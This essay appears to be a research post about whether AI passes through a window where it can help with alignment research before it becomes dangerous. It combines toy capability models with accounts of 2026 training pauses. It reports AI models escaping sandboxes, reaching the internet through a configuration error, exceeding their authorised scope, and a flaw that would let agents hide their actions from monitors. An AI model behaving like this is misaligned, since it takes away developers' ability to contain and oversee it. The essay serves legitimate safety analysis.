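
This advice conflicts with using weak strategic reasoning as a safeguard. While AI is only an assistant, being worse at planning than at coding can keep it manageable. But once developers want AI to do all the work, they have to build one that is much better at coding than the work requires, because its planning lags behind.

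Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to help by adding a lot of labour to the task of aligning the first AIs good enough to take over the research. He sets a fairly modest standard: the AI should robustly pursue what people intended when they rely on it for safety research, even on work that is hard to check. Rogero's standard is an AI whose values match humanity's entirely and would still match after it had reflected on them. Someone who applies Rogero's standard will see much less progress in the same experiments.

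They also disagree about whether the AI would want to rebel. Rogero assumes its goals are misaligned, because otherwise nobody would need its help with alignment. Greenblatt thinks AIs at this level are reasonably likely not to scheme, perhaps even without a special effort to prevent it. If he is right, developers could safely use some systems above the upper edge.

Another commenter, Simon Lermen, compares alignment to an excavation where nobody knows what is under the surface. If it's all sand, more diggers finish sooner. If there is bedrock, AI labour of roughly human ability will clear the sand and then get stuck. He thinks bedrock is more likely, and that would narrow the region or eliminate it.

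### Which ability comes first

Carlsmith expects that an AI that could take control from humanity could also do top-level alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. For example, if it wanted to build a stronger successor, it would need that successor to share its goals. So somebody would probably have an AI good enough to do the research, at least for a while, before any loss of control.

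Carlsmith's and Rogero's claims are about different levels of research ability, and there may be a useful range between the two levels. Carlsmith claims that any AI that can take over can also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, who haven't solved alignment. Rogero claims that any AI that can solve alignment can also take over. If both claims were about the same level of research, AI would become able to do the research and to take over at the same moment, which would leave no such range.

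Carlsmith's reason is also better evidence of what an AI could do eventually than of what it could do first, because an AI that had taken control could wait to build a successor until it had learned how to do so safely.

A developer with a capable system may still get little alignment research out of it. Carlsmith points out that the field is young, so there are few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Getting an AI to do a particular job well also takes a lot of tedious preparation, which somebody has to pay for. He worries that companies will automate capabilities research first, and learn to judge work that is harder to measure only when too little time is left for that to help.

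### How long a developer stays inside

Under the earlier invented rules, a system is useful when 0.7 × coding + 0.3 × strategy reaches 6, and dangerous when the lower of the two scores reaches 5. Suppose a developer's systems start at 5 for coding and 1 for strategy. Coding gains 2 points a year and strategy gains *r* points. After *t* years,

coding = 5 + 2*t* and strategy = 1 + *rt*.

The weighted sum starts at 3.8 and rises by 1.4 + 0.3*r* a year, so it reaches 6 after 2.2 / (1.4 + 0.3*r*) years. Coding is at the danger threshold from the start, so the systems become dangerous when strategy reaches 5, after 4/*r* years. The time spent in the band is therefore

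4/*r* − 2.2 / (1.4 + 0.3*r*).

| Strategy gain per year | Useful after | Dangerous after | Time in the band | Coding score on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 years | 4 years | 2.7 years | 10 |
| 2 | 1.10 years | 2 years | 11 months | 9 |
| 3 | 0.96 years | 1.33 years | 4.5 months | 7.7 |
| 6 | 0.69 years | 0.67 years | None | – |

(The scale ends at 10, so in the first row coding stops improving after two and a half years. The systems are already useful by then, so the dates don't change.)

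The band is the same size on the chart in every row, but when strategy improves three times as fast, the developer spends only about a seventh as long in it. This is because the systems become dangerous much sooner but useful only slightly sooner. If strategy improves by more than 5.6 points a year, the systems become dangerous before they become useful, and the developer never enters the band.

The time AI development spends in the region limits how much alignment research gets done. If AI doubles the pace of that research, researchers could do 5.4 years' worth of work at the original pace in 2.7 years, but only nine months' worth in 4.5 months.

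If AI development passes through the region quickly, outsiders may have even less time than developers to study the systems in it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, quotes a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If a dangerous successor came 4.5 months after a system entered the region, and the developer kept that system private for the first four months, the public would have about two weeks to examine it before the successor existed.

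### When the last missing skill arrives

Steady yearly gains are a simplification, because progress on a weak skill often comes in jumps. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick explains how a single weakness can hold back an otherwise ready system. He calls this a "reverse salient", a term from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electrical networks. Companies concentrate on whatever is holding their product back, and when they fix it, everything it blocked becomes possible at once.

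His example is making slides. AI could already summarise a book and organise the points for a presentation, but it had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Google's image model Nano Banana Pro then became good enough to draw each slide as a picture. AI had been able to do the harder intellectual work for over a year, so it became much better at presentations without much improvement in that work.

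The danger of an uneven system can jump in the same way. After three years on the slowest path in the table, a system scores 10 for coding and 4 for strategy. If a new training method raises strategy to 8, the system's danger doubles from 4 to 8 in a single release, and it leaves the band a year early. The same method would leave the danger of an even system at (4, 4) unchanged, because its coding score would still limit its danger to 4. Letting coding run ahead of strategy can therefore keep a developer in the band for longer but also end with the biggest jump.

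Mollick doesn't expect every fix to remove all of AI's remaining limits. So far each jump in capability has left other weaknesses, and some bottlenecks don't depend on capability. AI can find promising drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still have to wait for patients to respond. Routes to catastrophe may have similar delays, but a developer can rely on them only if it knows that every route has them. Mollick also expects little warning before a company removes the next weakness.

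### What steers the path

Customers want AI that can finish a job without help. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September announcement of the model, OpenAI told customers they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence" in the model's judgement. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is meant for even longer tasks, such as building a workbook to value a company. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If those figures are right, the same money buys more than three times as many attempts, which matters for any harm where many attempts can replace planning.

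In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski (2024) noticed this preference for autonomy early and gave three reasons for it. Training a model on finished work, such as completed pictures, is often easier than training it on the steps of working with somebody. A tool that produces a result at the press of a button is easier to imagine than a good way of collaborating. Such a tool also appeals more to the people who control company budgets than to the programmers who have to work with its output.

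AI's growing role in AI research also affects the path, because it may speed up progress in some skills more than others. On the path where strategy gains 3 points a year, if AI doubled the rate of progress in coding alone, the developer's time in the region would grow from 4.5 months to nearly nine. If AI instead doubled the rate of progress in strategy alone, the developer would miss the region. AI is currently best at research whose results a program can check, which favours coding. That could change once AI helps to build realistic simulations for training strategy.

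Developers can also choose which skills to improve. Demski argued that both publicly available models and those used inside AI companies should help safety research more than they help capabilities research. At the time, he found Claude useful for programming but useless for his mathematical and philosophical work on AI safety. His evidence was his own experience, and a commenter pointed out that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning, where models were already more helpful.

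Demski wanted engineers to work directly with alignment researchers and build tools to meet their needs. One tool would let a researcher mark a bad passage in a model's answer, choose a correction and see how the correction would change other answers before accepting it. He also argued that the researchers should have their own approach to alignment, because if their whole plan is to have AI speed up alignment research, there may be no actual research to speed up.

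Such a choice can make a big difference on the chart. Suppose the developer on the 4.5-month path shifts one point of yearly progress from strategy to coding, so that coding gains 3 points a year and strategy gains 2. Total progress is the same, but the system stays in the region for about 14 months. But the rules in this example cover only one route to catastrophe. On a route that mainly requires hacking skill, the same shift would bring the system to the upper edge sooner.

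Anthropic now has a rule that favours safety work through earlier access to new models rather than through the models' skills. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it may use it for alignment, security and safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei's suggestions include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one.

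Such waits would slow development more when each generation of models takes less time. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days and can't begin the next until it is allowed to use the last one. A 14-day wait would cut its pace by about 10%, and a 90-day wait by about 43%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because its researchers could keep working with older models. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, which is hard to separate from other research when both need the same code.

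### The pauses of 2026

Carlsmith's advice to slow down inside the band assumes that developers are able to stop. In 2026 two of them tried, briefly.

| When | What the developer held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training of its most advanced models | It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Late September | OpenAI: training and most internal use of its most capable models | It resumed after 11 days |
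| Late September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| November to January | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model | It plans to start in January |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, and that OpenAI moved resources to safety work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that training meant to prepare models for release stopped for two weeks.

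The September pause went further by covering use as well as training. After a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. The agents did useful security work during the pause, but most other internal use had stopped, so OpenAI's alignment researchers presumably lost their best AI assistants. Having that help is the main reason to pause inside the band.

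The repairs were also only partial evidence of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

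GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards did so 48% of the time. The decision shows that a test result can stop a release, but it didn't delay OpenAI for long, since a newer Astra was on sale seven weeks after the news.

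Anthropic's delay is longer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and no incident had forced the delay. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models learn much of their long-range planning from later training on long tasks, and a company can give its existing models more of this later training while pretraining is delayed.

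Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the new start date. In October, before it listed its shares, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches still accepts that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

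A six-week pause would add almost a third to a 4.5-month stay in the band, but only about 4% to a stay of 2.7 years. An 11-day pause would add 8% to the shorter stay. Such pauses are worth having if AI crosses the band quickly, but they are far shorter than what some people think alignment needs. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the safety research.

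According to Axios, many employees of the two companies no longer think it is safe to release their strongest models, and some want to stop training new ones. A model that is unsafe to release can still be in the band while it stays inside a well-guarded company, so these doubts don't show that development has crossed the upper edge. They do suggest that how close development is to that edge depends heavily on who has access to the models.

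### When rivals keep moving

One company's systems can still be in the band after a rival's have left it. Suppose a careful company's systems follow the slowest path in the table and a rival's follow the 4.5-month path. The rival has a dangerous system after 1.33 years, when the careful company has just built its first useful one. The careful company's system may be manageable for another 2.7 years, but people now also have to manage the rival's dangerous one.

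Companies give competition as their reason for not stopping alone. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay can use up much of a lead like that. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it didn't know what standards its rivals were following. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list commercial pressure as another obstacle, but note that OpenAI has put off going public this year while it works on safety.

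In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace two months later, within nine hours of one another. In early December, Axios reported that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary agreement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford its requirements more easily than small ones.

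Amodei and Lifland agree that AI development should slow down but disagree about stopping it. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time for a deal with China. If the deal fails and China is determined to race, he would have them resume as slowly as they can without losing the race. Amodei's position makes more sense if a year or two inside the band would be enough for alignment research. If the research needs longer, Lifland's makes more sense, because America's lead is too short to provide many years.

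OpenAI proposes shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

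A limit of this kind would again measure the band on a single scale. Two models with the same perplexity can have very different profiles, and later training can make a model a much better planner without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity, and for the first threshold it would concentrate on whether people can still monitor the model. Developers would have to rely heavily on those evaluations, because perplexity alone can't show whether a developer's next system is closer to (9, 2) or to (6, 6).
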